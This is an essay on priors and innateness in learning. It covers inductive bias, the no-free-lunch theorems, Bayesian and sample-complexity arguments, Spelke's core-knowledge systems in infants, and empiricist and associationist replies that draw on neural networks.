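# Priors and innateness in learning: what people are born knowing, and whether intelligence requires it

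## What a prior is and what "innate" means

Examples alone don't settle what a learner should conclude from them. The learner also relies on a prior, which is the set of expectations it holds before it meets a task, wherever they came from. People have long disagreed about how many human priors are present from birth. Nativists hold that the mind starts with a good deal of knowledge about particular domains, such as objects, numbers or other people, while empiricists hold that it starts with little beyond general ways of learning. Cain recounts in *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* that Plato took innate knowledge to be recollected from an earlier existence, and that Descartes thought God had implanted it. Aristotle, Locke and Hume were empiricists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Historical Controversies Surrounding Innateness* credits the linguist Noam Chomsky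 with nativism's recent revival.

The debate over innateness continues partly because people learn so quickly. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, gave forty people a simple game without instructions, and the players finished it in just under a minute, or about 3,000 actions. A learning program that started with no knowledge of the world needed about 4 million actions. That figure is now out of date, but the question of what knowledge the players brought to the game remains. They were adults who had seen ladders and fire before, so the result cannot show which part of their advantage, if any, they were born with.

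### Why every learner needs a bias

Suppose a device has three inputs, each 0 or 1, and one output. The inputs have eight possible combinations, and a rule fixes an output for each one, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. If a learner sees that 000 gives 0 and 011 gives 0, 64 of those rules still fit.

Of the 64 rules that still fit the examples, 32 output 0 for the input 100 and 32 output 1. The rules also split evenly on each of the other five unseen inputs. More examples do not change this. Even after seven of the eight inputs have been seen, two rules remain, and they give different outputs for the eighth. A learner that treats all the rules alike can memorise the outputs it has seen but has no basis for predicting the ones it has not.

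Now suppose the only rules allowed are the six that copy or negate one of the three inputs. Of the same two examples, the first eliminates all three negations, because each would turn 000 into 1, and the second eliminates copying the second or third input. The only rule left is "copy the first input", which determines the output for all six unseen cases.

The restriction to six rules is an inductive bias, which is anything that makes a learner prefer one generalisation over others that fit the same data. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that a learner needs such a bias to generalise beyond the examples it has seen. He defined bias as any basis for choosing between generalisations other than "strict consistency with the instances", a definition that Gordon and desJardins quote and then broaden. Without any such basis, the learner is left with the 32-to-32 tie.

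Wolpert (1996) proved in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* that any two learning algorithms have the same average error on cases outside the training data when all possible rules are weighted equally. This is one of the "no free lunch" theorems. It implies that cross-validation, the standard practice of choosing the method that does best on data held back for testing, does no better on this average than "anti-cross-validation", which chooses the method that does worst.

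*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives a version of the no-free-lunch result small enough to check by hand. On each of three mornings, someone predicts whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible rules for basing each prediction on the previous days. Each rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. Over all eight histories, then, a rule that learns from past breakfasts does no better than always predicting "tasty".

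The claim that all learning methods tie is too strong as a verdict on real ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain that weighting all rules equally assumes a world in which past cases carry no information about new ones. Nothing can be learned in such a world, so all methods tie there. Wolpert answered that anyone who believes past cases are informative has to justify that belief. They reply that he has to justify the equal weights and has not done so, which seems right.

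A weaker result survives. Any learner that amounts to a fixed mapping from data to conclusions will do badly in some situation where another learner does well, so no learner of that kind is universal. This rules out the blank slate in its most literal form, but it gives nativists very little support, because the theorem doesn't specify what the bias is or where it came from. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that many standard algorithms take their bias as an input, in the form of a set of candidate rules that the user supplies along with the data. The algorithm itself can then be quite general.

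Philosophers met the same difficulty much earlier. Hume doubted that anyone could justify inferring future cases from past ones. Nelson Goodman added that even a guarantee that past patterns will continue would not help much, since the past always contains several patterns that support different predictions. Scientific method doesn't avoid this problem either. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) concludes that scientists' preference for testing on fresh data must correspond to a bias towards some possible worlds over others.

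### Bias in degrees

A list of permitted rules is a crude sort of bias. Bayes' rule allows a graded one, in which every hypothesis gets a probability before the data arrive. In the notation that Colombo (2017) uses in *Bayesian cognitive science, predictive brains, and the nativism debate*, h is a hypothesis and d the data:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / Σ P(d | h′) × P(h′)

P(h) is the prior probability of the hypothesis. P(d | h), the likelihood, is how probable the data would be if the hypothesis were true. The sum runs over every hypothesis h′ in the hypothesis space, the set of rules the learner can consider, and it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

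In the three-input example, a learner could give each of the six copy-or-negate rules a prior probability of 15% and spread the remaining 10% evenly over the other 250 rules. After the same two examples, "copy the first input" has a probability of about 86%. The learner then predicts with 93% confidence that 100 will give 1, so it generalises almost as confidently as the learner with only six rules.

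The difference between the two learners shows when the bias is wrong. Suppose the true rule is "give 1 when the second and third inputs differ", which also fits both examples, and a third example shows that 001 gives 1. This eliminates the last of the six rules, so the strict learner has none left. The Bayesian learner still has 32 odd rules, all equally probable, so it gives each unseen case a 50% chance of being 1. It can still find the true rule, but only by seeing all eight inputs. If the true rule had started with a probability of zero, no evidence could have raised it, because zero times any likelihood is zero. A learner therefore never learns a true rule outside its hypothesis space, however many examples it sees.

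### How many examples a bias saves

For a learner that chooses any rule fitting all its data, there is a simple bound on how many examples are enough:

m = (ln |H| + ln (1/δ)) / ε

Here |H| is the number of rules in the hypothesis space, ε is the highest error rate allowed on new cases, and δ is the risk of exceeding it. The result comes from Blumer and colleagues in 1987, according to a University of Wisconsin lecture.

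In the proof, a rule is bad if its error rate exceeds ε. A bad rule fits one random example with probability at most 1 − ε, so it fits m independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most exp(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them fits all m examples is at most |H| × exp(−εm). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for m gives the number of examples needed. The proof assumes that training and test cases come independently from the same source. It also assumes that some rule in the space fits the data, and a strong bias may exclude every rule that does.

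Ten binary inputs give 1,024 possible cases and 20 rules that copy or negate a single input. For a learner restricted to those 20 rules, the bound is about 60 examples for 90% accuracy with 95% confidence (ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05). An unrestricted learner chooses among 2¹⁰²⁴ rules. It gets every case it has seen right and, averaged over all those rules, half of the rest. To expect 90% accuracy overall, it must see about 820 of the 1,024 cases, since it would guess about 102 of the remaining 204 correctly.

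The bound on the number of examples grows only with the logarithm of the size of the hypothesis space. This matters for any argument about how much a learner needs built in, because a fairly loose bias already gives most of the reduction in examples. Doubling the list from 20 rules to 40 adds seven examples. With ten inputs, there are 59,050 rules of the form "give 1 when these inputs are on and those are off", including the copy-or-negate rules, and a space that holds all of them raises the bound only to about 140 examples.

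The gap widens with more inputs. The textbook chapter *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space*, from *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, calculates how many examples are enough to guarantee at most 5% error 99% of the time with thirty inputs. The formula gives 752 for rules of the on-and-off kind and about 14.9 billion for all possible rules, more than ten times the number of distinct cases. The second figure is plainly higher than necessary, since a learner could write down the whole table with fewer examples, though that is all an unrestricted learner can do.

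### A prior need not be innate

This mathematics doesn't depend on where a prior came from. A learner that starts a new task with strong expectations may have inherited them or learned them from an earlier task.

People tell bumps from dents by their shading, assuming that light comes from above. Writers on innateness often cite this assumption as inborn knowledge, and there is some evidence for that in birds. Hershberger raised chickens in cages lit from below, and they still behaved as though light came from above. Colombo contrasts this with human studies. In one, Adams and colleagues let adults touch the shapes they were judging, and the adults could feel from the shapes that the light was coming from the side. Their assumption then shifted towards the side, even in a different task. In another study, of children aged 4 to 12, the assumption's influence grew with age.

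Colombo takes these results as evidence against innateness in the sense of rigid development. The adult experiment gives this view less support than it seems to, because training can change a trait that was not originally learned. Smiling, an example from Mameli and Bateson's *Innateness and the sciences* (2006), appears reliably in the fifth or sixth week after birth, and social life then changes it a great deal. Learning could explain the children's results, but so could slow maturation. Whichever explanation is right, a psychologist can put a prior into a model of the mind without siding with nativists or empiricists, which is Colombo's broader point.

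### What "innate" could mean

Mameli and Bateson reviewed many candidate definitions of "innate" and found none entirely satisfactory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009), they identified as many as 26 distinct properties that people associate with the word. Four of these matter most for learning.

The plainest definition of "innate", "present at birth", excludes much sexual and parental behaviour, which most people would call innate even though it appears only in adulthood. It can also include learned abilities, because learning begins before birth. Mallard ducklings, for example, recognise the adult call of their species better if they have heard their own calls inside the egg, even though those calls sound quite different from the adult one.

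In a second sense, a trait is innate if it is robust, meaning that it develops in much the same form across a range of environments. The biologist C. H. Waddington pictured development as a ball rolling down a valley, where the deeper the valley, the harder it is to knock the ball off course. This sense has the advantage of making innateness a matter of degree, but it depends on which environments count. Practically everyone learns from drinking that water quenches thirst, so a belief can be robust across ordinary environments and still be learned. Robustness to one influence also predicts little about robustness to another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the male cowbird's song depends rather little on the songs of other males and a good deal on how females respond, so a researcher who varied only the songs of other males would call it innate.

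The philosopher Richard Samuels proposed a third sense, in which an innate trait is psychologically primitive, meaning that there is no psychological explanation of how the organism acquired it, though there may be a biological one. This definition avoids having to settle what learning is. But damage to the front of the brain can cause antisocial dispositions without any psychological process, and hardly anyone would call those dispositions innate. Samuels therefore adds that the trait must result from normal development, which then also needs a definition.

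The remaining sense, "not learned", is the closest to ordinary usage, but its weakness is that "learning" has several meanings. A good deal of the brain's wiring is unlearned if learning means testing hypotheses, yet much of that same wiring is learned if learning means any change that sensory activity causes in a neural network. Other cases fall awkwardly in between. Some songbirds have to hear their own species' song to sing it, while others need only hear some kind of song to produce their own species' song.

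The question of what a learner must have before it starts is about what is not acquired by learning, so that is still the sense of "innate" to keep. Presence at birth and robustness are then evidence that a trait is innate, but neither is conclusive. People make mistakes when they switch between the senses without noticing. *New thinking, innateness and inherited representation* calls it highly unreliable to infer from "evolution shaped this trait" that "it is innate", and from there that "it does not depend on learning". Some philosophers and biologists would drop the word altogether. Cain thinks that goes too far because people can sensibly ask what is innate without a settled account of innateness, just as they can ask what they know without a settled theory of knowledge.

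### Content and architecture

Nativists and empiricists agree that the mind has some innate structure, as Colombo stresses, but disagree about what kind. A content bias is a built-in representation of what the world is like, for instance that an object still exists when a screen hides it. An architectural bias lies in the wiring, the learning rules and the goals. For example, image-recognition networks often apply the same small filter at every position in the picture, so they treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears, even though they have no built-in representation of objects.

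Innate knowledge and specialised wiring can each exist without the other. Colombo, following Samuels, allows that a single general-purpose mechanism could draw on a large innate store of knowledge about particular subjects. An empiricist can also accept a lot of specialised wiring and still deny that it contains any knowledge.

It is hard to tell stored knowledge from a structural constraint by observing behaviour. A learner limited to six rules might store a list of them, or it might be a circuit that can connect only one input at a time to the output, with a switch that reverses the signal. Both would give the same answers, so an experiment that finds a bias in an infant's behaviour does not by itself show that the infant has stored knowledge.

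### Four senses of "necessary"

Claims that priors are necessary can mean very different things, and writers on both sides move between them.

1. *Necessary for any learning.* Some bias is, as the 32-to-32 tie and the weaker no-free-lunch result establish. That holds for a newborn, a spam filter and a chess program alike, and it implies nothing about objects, agents or number.

2. *Necessary for learning at human speed.* The sample bound makes this plausible, because a learner cannot generalise reliably from a handful of examples unless it starts with a small or heavily weighted set of hypotheses. An adult may have spent twenty years acquiring those weights.

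3. *Necessary for human minds as they develop.* This is a question about one species: whether children could come to think as they do without innate knowledge of particular domains. Only evidence about children, and about animals whose development resembles theirs, can settle it. If the answer is yes, some other kind of learner might still reach the same abilities by another route.

4. *Necessary for intelligence of any kind.* A single counterexample would refute this claim, provided people could agree on what counts as one. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, complains that existing definitions are too closely modelled on human beings. If intelligence means resemblance to people, human priors come close to being necessary by definition. Chen prefers to define it as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from the predictions. On that definition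 the question stays open, and an experiment showing that infants expect hidden objects to persist would not close it.

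## The view that infants are born with core knowledge

Elizabeth Spelke, a developmental psychologist at Harvard, has made the fullest case that human minds start with knowledge of particular domains. In *What Babies Know* (2022), she proposes six inborn systems, which she calls core knowledge. She thinks children learn quickly because these systems already represent the most general properties of the things children have to learn about.

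| System | What it represents | A known limit in infants or toddlers |
|---|---|---|
| Places | Distances and directions of the surfaces people move among | Disoriented toddlers make no use of wall colours |
| Objects | Solid, lasting bodies that move as one piece | Infants make little use of shape or colour to keep track of them |
| Number | The rough size of a set | Newborns do not distinguish 4 from 8 |
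| Geometry of forms | Shapes and uses of things, perhaps originally plants | The least studied system |
| Agents | Beings that move themselves and pursue goals efficiently | Newborns attend equally to a walking human and a walking hen |
| Social beings | Beings that share experiences and form bonds | Newborns respond equally to the gaze of a person and a sheep |

Spelke places these systems between perception and belief. Like perception, they work automatically and outside awareness, but they concern things that nobody can sense directly, such as the solidity of an untouched object. They also stay the same when beliefs change. Adults tell children that the earth moves around the sun, but Spelke holds that the adults' own object system still treats inanimate things as changing their motion only on contact.

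In *Précis of What Babies Know* and the replies published with it, Spelke (2024) answered criticism of her first definition of "innate" with a better one. A system is innate if it is present and working the first time an infant gets usable information about the things it represents. This makes "not learned" testable in animals, because researchers can control their first encounters with those things, which they can rarely do with human infants. Many of the infants in the best-known experiments were several months old, so Spelke relies on studies of newborns and of animals, such as newly hatched chicks, to show that the knowledge comes before experience.

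She also argues from evolution. The last common ancestor of people and fish lived some 500 million years ago, and any system that both inherited from it had to be useful in very different surroundings. A concept like *plant* would help far more of that ancestor's descendants than a concept like *coconut*. This is a good reason to expect any innate concepts to be abstract, but it doesn't show that innate concepts exist, because distant species living in the same physical world might instead learn the same things about it.

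### What looking times measure

Infants can't say what they expect, so psychologists measure how long they look at an event. Perez and Feigenson (2022), in *Violations of expectation trigger infants to search for explanations*, describe a classic 1992 experiment by Spelke and colleagues. Infants aged two and a half months watched a ball roll down a ramp and behind a screen, towards a wall. When the experimenters lifted the screen, infants looked longer if the ball was beyond the wall than if it had stopped in front of it. Psychologists usually take this to mean that the infants expected the wall to stop the ball.

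In another version of the method, experimenters repeat one display until the infant gets bored and looks at it less, and then alternate two new displays. The infant should look longer at whichever new display seems more different from the old one, which gives a clue to how the infant understood the old display.

A difference in looking times shows only that infants can tell two events apart. *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* points out that expected and unexpected outcomes must differ visually in some way. Developmental psychologists still disagree about whether such differences could explain the results, though good designs make that explanation less likely. In Perez and Feigenson's ramp experiment, infants first saw a toy roll to the end of the stage. The experimenters then added a barrier, so the impossible outcome left the toy in the more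 familiar place.

Stahl and Kibbe (2022), in *Great expectations*, cite another control. Six-month-olds looked longer when a doll's face had turned into a ball behind a screen, or a ball into a face. When the face was upside down, the visual change was just as large, but the infants did not look longer. Stahl and Kibbe also cite other measures that agree with looking times. For example, when infants see one object where there should be two, their brains show electrical activity that researchers associate with detecting errors.

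Different measures of infants' surprise do not always agree. *No clear evidence for a domain-general violation of expectation effect* (Michel, Langeloh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the pupils of nine- to ten-month-olds widen at impossible outcomes involving actions, cohesion, number and solidity. It found no effect in any of the four domains, although brain recordings from a partly overlapping group of infants had shown one across all four. Only 21 of the 65 infants tested gave enough data, and the events were shown as sequences of still pictures, so the result is weak evidence that infants lack these expectations. It is a better reason not to treat any single bodily response as a direct measure of surprise.

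Stahl and Kibbe base their defence on the whole pattern of results and accept that some findings, such as those on infants' grasp of false beliefs, have replicated inconsistently. I find their case convincing for the narrower claim that infants have expectations, but looking times can't show where an expectation came from, and infants sometimes learn one within a single session.

### What counts as an object

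Four principles govern the object system. Cohesion means an object's parts stay connected as it moves. Continuity means it travels along an unbroken path and continues to exist when out of sight. Solidity means two objects cannot occupy the same place at once. Contact means an inanimate object changes its motion only when something touches it. Infants do not apply the contact principle to people, but Saxe, Tzelnic and Carey (2005), in *Five month old infants know humans are solid like inanimate objects*, found that infants do expect people to be solid.

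In 1983 Philip Kellman and Spelke showed four-month-olds a rod whose middle was hidden behind a block. Once the infants were looking less, the experimenters removed the block and alternately showed them a complete rod and two short rods separated by a gap. Infants who had seen a still rod looked at both for equally long, so they had apparently formed no view about what the block hid. Infants who had seen the two ends move back and forth together looked longer at the two short rods, as if they had taken the ends to belong to one object.

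In a later experiment, the infant's chair moved too. When the chair and the rod moved together, the rod's image stayed in the centre of the infant's view, and infants still connected the rod's ends into one object. When only the chair moved, the image shifted but infants did not connect the ends. So they were responding to the rod's movement through space, not just to its image moving across the eye. Newborns also connect the ends, but only when the rod moves in rapid, strobe-like jumps, which suggests to Spelke that the ability starts in an old part of the brain beneath the cortex.

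In 1996, Fei Xu and Susan Carey found a limit to infants' knowledge of objects. Ten-month-olds repeatedly watched a toy duck and a child's shoe come out from opposite sides of a screen, one at a time. The experimenters then removed the screen, revealing either both objects or only one. The infants' looking times did not indicate that they expected two. Yet they had noticed the difference between the duck and the shoe, because they looked longer during the alternation than infants who saw two identical shoes.

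In a related experiment, the objects appeared from behind two screens with a visible gap between them, and nothing ever crossed the gap. Infants then looked longer at a single object. They seem to count objects by their paths rather than by their kind. That is hard to explain if infants learn whichever cues predict best, since the objects around them do not change from one kind into another. However, a general learner with a poor memory might make the same mistake. Infants of about nine months do expect two objects when a speaker names each one, saying "Look, a truck" and then "Look, a duck".

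### Number, places and agents

Véronique Izard and colleagues (2009) tested newborns' sense of number by playing them sequences of 4 or 12 syllables while showing them arrays of 4 or 12 shapes. The infants looked longer when the numbers matched, but they showed no such preference when the numbers were 4 and 8. Six-month-olds can distinguish numbers in that two-to-one ratio, so the sense of number becomes more precise with age.

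A sequence of 12 syllables can also differ from a sequence of 4 in its length or pace, so infants might respond to duration. To address this, Gennari and colleagues (2023) played sequences of tones to three-month-olds who were resting or asleep and recorded their brain activity with 256 sensors. They trained a classifier to tell 4 tones from 12 when duration could not distinguish them. The same classifier also worked on the infants' responses to pictures, with no further training. This is strong evidence that infants respond to number itself at three months. It doesn't show whether the core system is imprecise or whether perception and memory blur an exact one, which Spelke now says is unknown.

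The evidence on places began with experiments in which Ken Cheng and Randy Gallistel let rats see where food was in a rectangular room and then disoriented them. The rats searched according to the shape of the room and ignored an obvious white wall. Diagonally opposite corners of a rectangle have the same shape, such as a long wall on the left and a short one on the right, so the rats couldn't identify the correct corner by shape alone.

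Linda Hermer and Spelke hid a toy in a rectangular room and slowly turned 18-month-olds around with their eyes closed. The disoriented toddlers did worse than the researchers had expected, searching by the room's shape and ignoring brightly coloured walls and other landmarks. They did use landmarks when they had not lost their bearings. Sang Ah Lee and colleagues later made a square room look slightly rectangular by putting dots of different sizes on its walls, and children found their bearings as if the room were rectangular.

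Adults in such experiments use both shape and landmarks. In a room without landmarks, many said they had guessed, but they searched only in corners of the right shape. This is some of the best evidence that a system from early life keeps working outside awareness. But eighteen months is plenty of time to learn about rooms, so the toddlers' behaviour alone is weak evidence about what is innate.

The evidence for core knowledge of agents starts at three months. Infants watched a hand reach over a barrier to an object that lit up when the hand touched it. After the experimenters removed the barrier, infants looked longer if the hand still took the roundabout route. The effect disappeared when the object lit up without contact, so infants seem to expect efficient movement from things that cause changes. Spelke is more cautious about the well-known finding that infants prefer puppets that help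 others, because the infants may just be interested in a character that ends a run of failures.

### A physics engine in the mind

Tomer Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum (2020) propose that the object system resembles a physics engine, the program that moves things around in a video game. It represents each object by its size, rough shape, mass, position and motion, and repeatedly uses approximate mechanics to calculate where everything will be a moment later. An infant whose mind worked similarly could predict what a ball will do behind a screen.

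The same model can also work backwards, from what an infant sees to what the infant can't see. In Bayes' rule, each hypothesis h is then a possible hidden scene, and the engine supplies P(d | h), the probability that this scene would produce what the infant saw. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an infant gives a 95% probability to an intact wall and 5% to a wall with a hole. A ball ends up beyond an intact wall 1% of the time, perhaps because the infant missed something, and beyond a wall with a hole 90% of the time. The infant then sees the ball beyond the wall:

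P(hole | ball beyond wall) = (0.90 × 0.05) / (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95) ≈ 0.83

The outcome had a probability of only about 5% beforehand, which is why it is surprising, and it makes the hole the best explanation.

Infants may reason in something like this way. In an experiment that Perez and Feigenson recount, an object passed behind a U-shaped screen that was too low in the middle to hide it, yet the object never appeared there. Three-month-olds looked longer at this event than at a possible one, but infants two weeks older did not. Renée Baillargeon suggested that the older infants had worked out that there were two objects, one behind each arm of the U. This kind of interpretation is risky because equal looking could then count as evidence of knowledge, just as longer looking does. Baillargeon checked it by first showing infants that there was only one object, and the older ones then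 looked longer at the impossible event too.

Two-year-olds' mistakes are harder to explain. In experiments reported in Hood and colleagues' *Predicting the outcomes of physical events*, children watched a toy drop behind a screen and then searched for it. Two-year-olds ignored whether a barrier would have stopped its fall, though children of two and a half succeeded. If young infants can mentally simulate what will happen next, it is odd that toddlers can't use the simulation to decide where to reach. Perhaps the simulation is not available for planning, or the task makes too many other demands. Infants do sometimes look ahead to where a hidden object is most likely to appear, so the failure is not a general inability to predict.

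The proposal also doesn't explain how a newborn's brain would come to have a physics engine. Spelke points out that spontaneous activity in the visual system of fetal mice resembles the patterns they will later see as they move. She suggests that similar activity might simulate solid, moving bodies before birth, but for objects this is only a guess.

### How core knowledge could speed up learning

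A child who hears "blicket" as someone points at a spotted dog has to decide whether it means *animal*, *dog* or *dalmatian*. Carey observes in *Concept Innateness, Concept Continuity, and Bootstrapping* that the child can choose among these meanings only if it already has the concepts. The same is true of learned biases. An infant may discover that the objects in each bag are all one colour, but only if it can already represent objects, bags and colours. Core knowledge would supply some of the concepts a child uses to form hypotheses, and so determine what the child keeps track of.

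This argument shows that learning has to start from some representations, but not that *object* must be one of them, since a child might build that concept from simpler sensory ones. Carey replied in 2011 that her critics had not explained how a child could do this. Her challenge was fair, but it relies on the lack of a rival account and would weaken if someone produced one.

Infants might also use core knowledge to recognize when there is something to learn. Stahl and Feigenson (2015), in *Observing the unexpected enhances infants' learning and exploration*, showed 110 eleven-month-olds either an event that broke a core principle or a nearly identical one that did not. Infants learned new facts about an object more effectively, and explored it more, after it had seemed to do something impossible. They also tended to bang an object that had seemed to pass through a wall and to drop one that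 had seemed to float.

Perez and Feigenson repeated the exploration part with 46 infants. After the ramp event, each infant had 30 seconds with the toy from the event and a new toy. Infants who had seen the toy pass through the wall explored it more than infants who had seen it stop. In a second experiment, the experimenter showed the infants a large hole in the wall after the event, and their extra interest in the toy disappeared. A third experiment gave the same result. This counts against the idea that surprise merely excites infants, because they had already been surprised when they saw the hole that explained the event.

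The replication came from Feigenson's own laboratory, and in 2022 only a few published studies had tested whether surprise makes infants explore. In one of them, by Sim and Xu, thirteen-month-olds explored a box more after someone had drawn balls of a single colour from its mixed contents. Surprise therefore seems to guide exploration even when the event is improbable but physically possible. Expectations that infants had learned in their first eleven months could have the same effect, so these experiments show how a prior can speed up learning without showing that the prior is innate.

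### Disagreements among nativists

Carey accepts innate core systems but thinks they fall well short of adult concepts. An infant who keeps track of three hidden objects has one mental symbol for each object and none for *three*. The number is only implicit in how the infant compares one set with another. This kind of tracking works only up to about three objects, and the system for larger numbers is approximate, so neither can represent exactly seven.

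Carey calls her solution Quinian bootstrapping, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. Children learn a set of symbols and the relations among them before the symbols have their full meaning. For exact number, the symbols are the counting words, which children can recite in order long before they understand them. They gradually connect the first few words with sets they can keep track of. Eventually they work out that each word in the list stands for one more thing than the word before it, which gives "seven" a meaning that no core system contained.

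In a commentary on Spelke's book, Carey extends the point to the ideas of *same* and *different*. Infants can notice that all the syllables in a sequence are the same when there are four or fewer, but not when there are five or six. They seem to hold a picture-like pattern in mind, with no separate symbol for *same*. Almost no two-year-olds, fewer than half of three-year-olds and about 80% of four-year-olds have mastered the words "same" and "different". Carey concludes that sentence-like thought comes from a seventh core system, for language.

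Spelke agrees that language takes children beyond core knowledge, but thinks it does so mainly by letting them combine the systems and by pointing them to concepts that other people find useful. She cites deaf adults who grew up using gestures they had invented and no conventional language, some of whom have a limited grasp of exact number. This fits both accounts, since these adults had neither a shared language nor a list of counting words.

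Researchers also disagree about whether experience can change core knowledge. *Children and adults can suspend core principles about objects and agents* reports that a small amount of counterevidence on a screen is enough to make people set aside principles such as solidity. Spelke responds to similar findings in preschoolers by saying that the children's explicit beliefs had changed but their core systems had not. She may be right, but this makes her claim harder to test, because nothing people say about objects can then count against it.

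Margolis and Laurence (2024), in *Concepts, Core Knowledge, and the Rationalism-Empiricism Debate*, think six systems are too few. They are interested in everything unlearned in the mind from which people acquire their concepts. That could include isolated concepts, biases of attention, special kinds of memory and a universal grammar. These don't have to resemble core systems or be present at birth. Margolis and Laurence would also add exact representations of one, two and three.

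Spelke resists adding so much because of what she calls the curse of a compositional mind. A child who can combine many innate concepts can form a vast number of thoughts and may take too long to find the useful ones. The problem is mainly search time, because the bound on the number of examples needed rises only slowly as the hypothesis space grows.

Margolis and Laurence reply that adults have far more concepts than infants and manage well. This is not decisive, because adults have language, which is Spelke's own remedy for the curse. Their better argument is that a learner who could represent only how things are would have no way to form the idea of how they might have been.

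Spelke concedes that representations of possibility may be innate, but thinks they build on the core system for places. When a rat meets an unexpected barrier, brain cells that normally mark its location fire in sequences that match several possible routes, and the rat then picks one. The philosopher Alexandre Duval argues that navigation alone needs more than the core system for places. Animals also keep track of how far and in which direction they have travelled, and the cells involved respond to smells, which the geometric system is supposed to ignore. He treats Spelke's six core systems as a minimum.

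## The view that general learning is enough

Empiricists argue that people can learn about particular domains, such as objects or number, from experience, using a general way of learning. They don't think a newborn's mind is blank, and most accept a good deal of inborn wiring.

In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the psychologist Gary Marcus, himself a nativist, argues that a mind's abilities depend on inborn algorithms, inborn formats for representing things, inborn knowledge, and experience. In this scheme, a true blank slate would have no inborn knowledge or formats and only a minimal algorithm, such as a rule for adjusting connections after a reward. The deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun comes close to the blank-slate view. In a 2017 debate, Marcus listed ten things that AI might need from the start, including representations of objects and causality, and LeCun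 said that none of them had to be innate. Yet LeCun is best known for his work on convolution, the use of one small filter across a whole image. In 1989 he defended it by arguing that networks need some prior knowledge of a task to generalise well.

### Inborn wiring without inborn ideas

The classic statement of empiricism in developmental psychology is *Rethinking Innateness* (1996), by Jeffrey Elman, Elizabeth Bates, Annette Karmiloff-Smith and three colleagues. They distinguished inborn representations from inborn architecture and timing. A representation, in their sense, is a detailed pattern of connection strengths that amounts to a piece of knowledge. Architecture covers the types of neuron, the layers and the connections between regions, while timing covers when each part matures. They thought that inborn representations were rare in the cortex, and that most inborn influence on development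 came from architecture and timing.

Some of their evidence came from surgery on animals. Mriganka Sur and colleagues rerouted signals from newborn ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles sound, and cells there came to respond to visual patterns. This result would be surprising if knowledge were already wired into the cortex at birth. It is weaker evidence against Spelke, who suspects that the object system starts in older regions beneath the cortex.

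Elman's own example of timing was a network that learned to predict the next word in artificial sentences. It failed on complex sentences when it had its full memory from the start, but succeeded when its memory started small and grew. Immaturity can therefore bias learning without any built-in grammar. The example is less certain than the principle, because Douglas Rohde and David Plaut reported in 1999 that similar networks learned better without the early memory limit.

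Karmiloff-Smith later argued that specialised parts of the mind are mostly products of development. Adults with Williams syndrome, a genetic disorder, tend to speak relatively well and handle numbers badly, as if one inborn system had survived while another failed. But in a 1999 study by Sarah Paterson and colleagues, toddlers with the syndrome did comparatively well with small numbers, and their vocabularies were as delayed as those of toddlers with Down syndrome. So psychologists can't infer the inborn state of the mind from the adult one. The number result is weaker evidence than the vocabulary result, since toddlers may keep track of two or three objects with a different system from the one adults use for larger quantities.

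Some empiricists allow inborn biases about particular subjects as long as they lie outside the central mechanisms of learning. For example, newborns turn towards face-like patterns, and Mark Johnson, who co-wrote the book, proposed that this crude preference ensures that the cortex gets plenty of faces to learn from. Cecilia Heyes and colleagues argued more generally in 2020 that evolution has specialised perception, attention, motivation and movement, but has left the central mechanisms of learning much the same for every subject.

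The philosopher Cameron Buckner defends a moderate empiricism in *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines* (2023). He accepts inborn faculties, such as memory, attention and imagination, as long as they can work on any subject and contain no inborn ideas. He argues that the success of neural networks supports this view, because the same architectures work across many psychological domains.

### The new associationism

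Associationists hold that minds learn by gradually adjusting connections in response to experience. An influential theory of conditioning, by Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner, makes this precise. For a single signal, such as a bell before food, it amounts to:

new expectation = old expectation + rate × (outcome − old expectation)

If food counts as 1 and the learning rate is 0.2, a dog's expectation of food rises from 0 to 0.2 after one pairing, to 0.36 after two and to 0.49 after three, with each step smaller than the last because the error is smaller.

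The philosopher Daniel Rothschild, in *The New Associationism* (2026), argues that modern AI supports a modest version of this view. He begins with supervised learning, in which a system guesses an answer, compares it with the correct one and adjusts itself to reduce the error. Rothschild argues that this method is less narrow than it seems, because learners can often create the correct answers that life rarely supplies. To train a language model, engineers hide a word and use it as the answer. To train an image generator, they add known noise to a picture and have the network predict the noise.

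Chess is harder, because a player learns only at the end whether the moves were good. In temporal-difference learning, the program predicts its chance of winning and treats each later prediction as the correct answer for the earlier one. If it predicts a 50% chance before a move and 70% after it, then with a learning rate of 0.1 it raises the first estimate to 52%. Over many games, the final results gradually change its predictions for earlier and earlier positions, back to the opening.

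All these systems learn by the same rule, gradient descent, which changes each connection slightly in whichever direction reduces the error. The rule is the same whether the network is learning about pictures, words or chess. Bayesian theories also apply to every domain, but they need a new hypothesis space and new priors for each one. Rothschild grants that someone could describe almost any problem as supervised learning. He says the discovery is that networks can solve so many of the problems once researchers have recast them this way.

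He concludes that a once-powerful objection has nearly collapsed. In 2002 the philosopher Peter Carruthers could still write that, for principled reasons, such networks could not explain structured thinking or learning from a single example.

Rothschild acknowledges that AI systems train on vastly more data than any person encounters, use learning algorithms with no known biological counterpart, and fail in ways that people don't. He therefore claims only that if these systems are useful models of human learning, then human learning is associationist at its core. He thinks they are reasonable provisional models because the tasks are similar and nobody has a well-developed theory of how people learn. Dopamine signals in mammals' brains also provide suggestive evidence, since they track the gap between expected and actual reward, much as temporal-difference learning would require.

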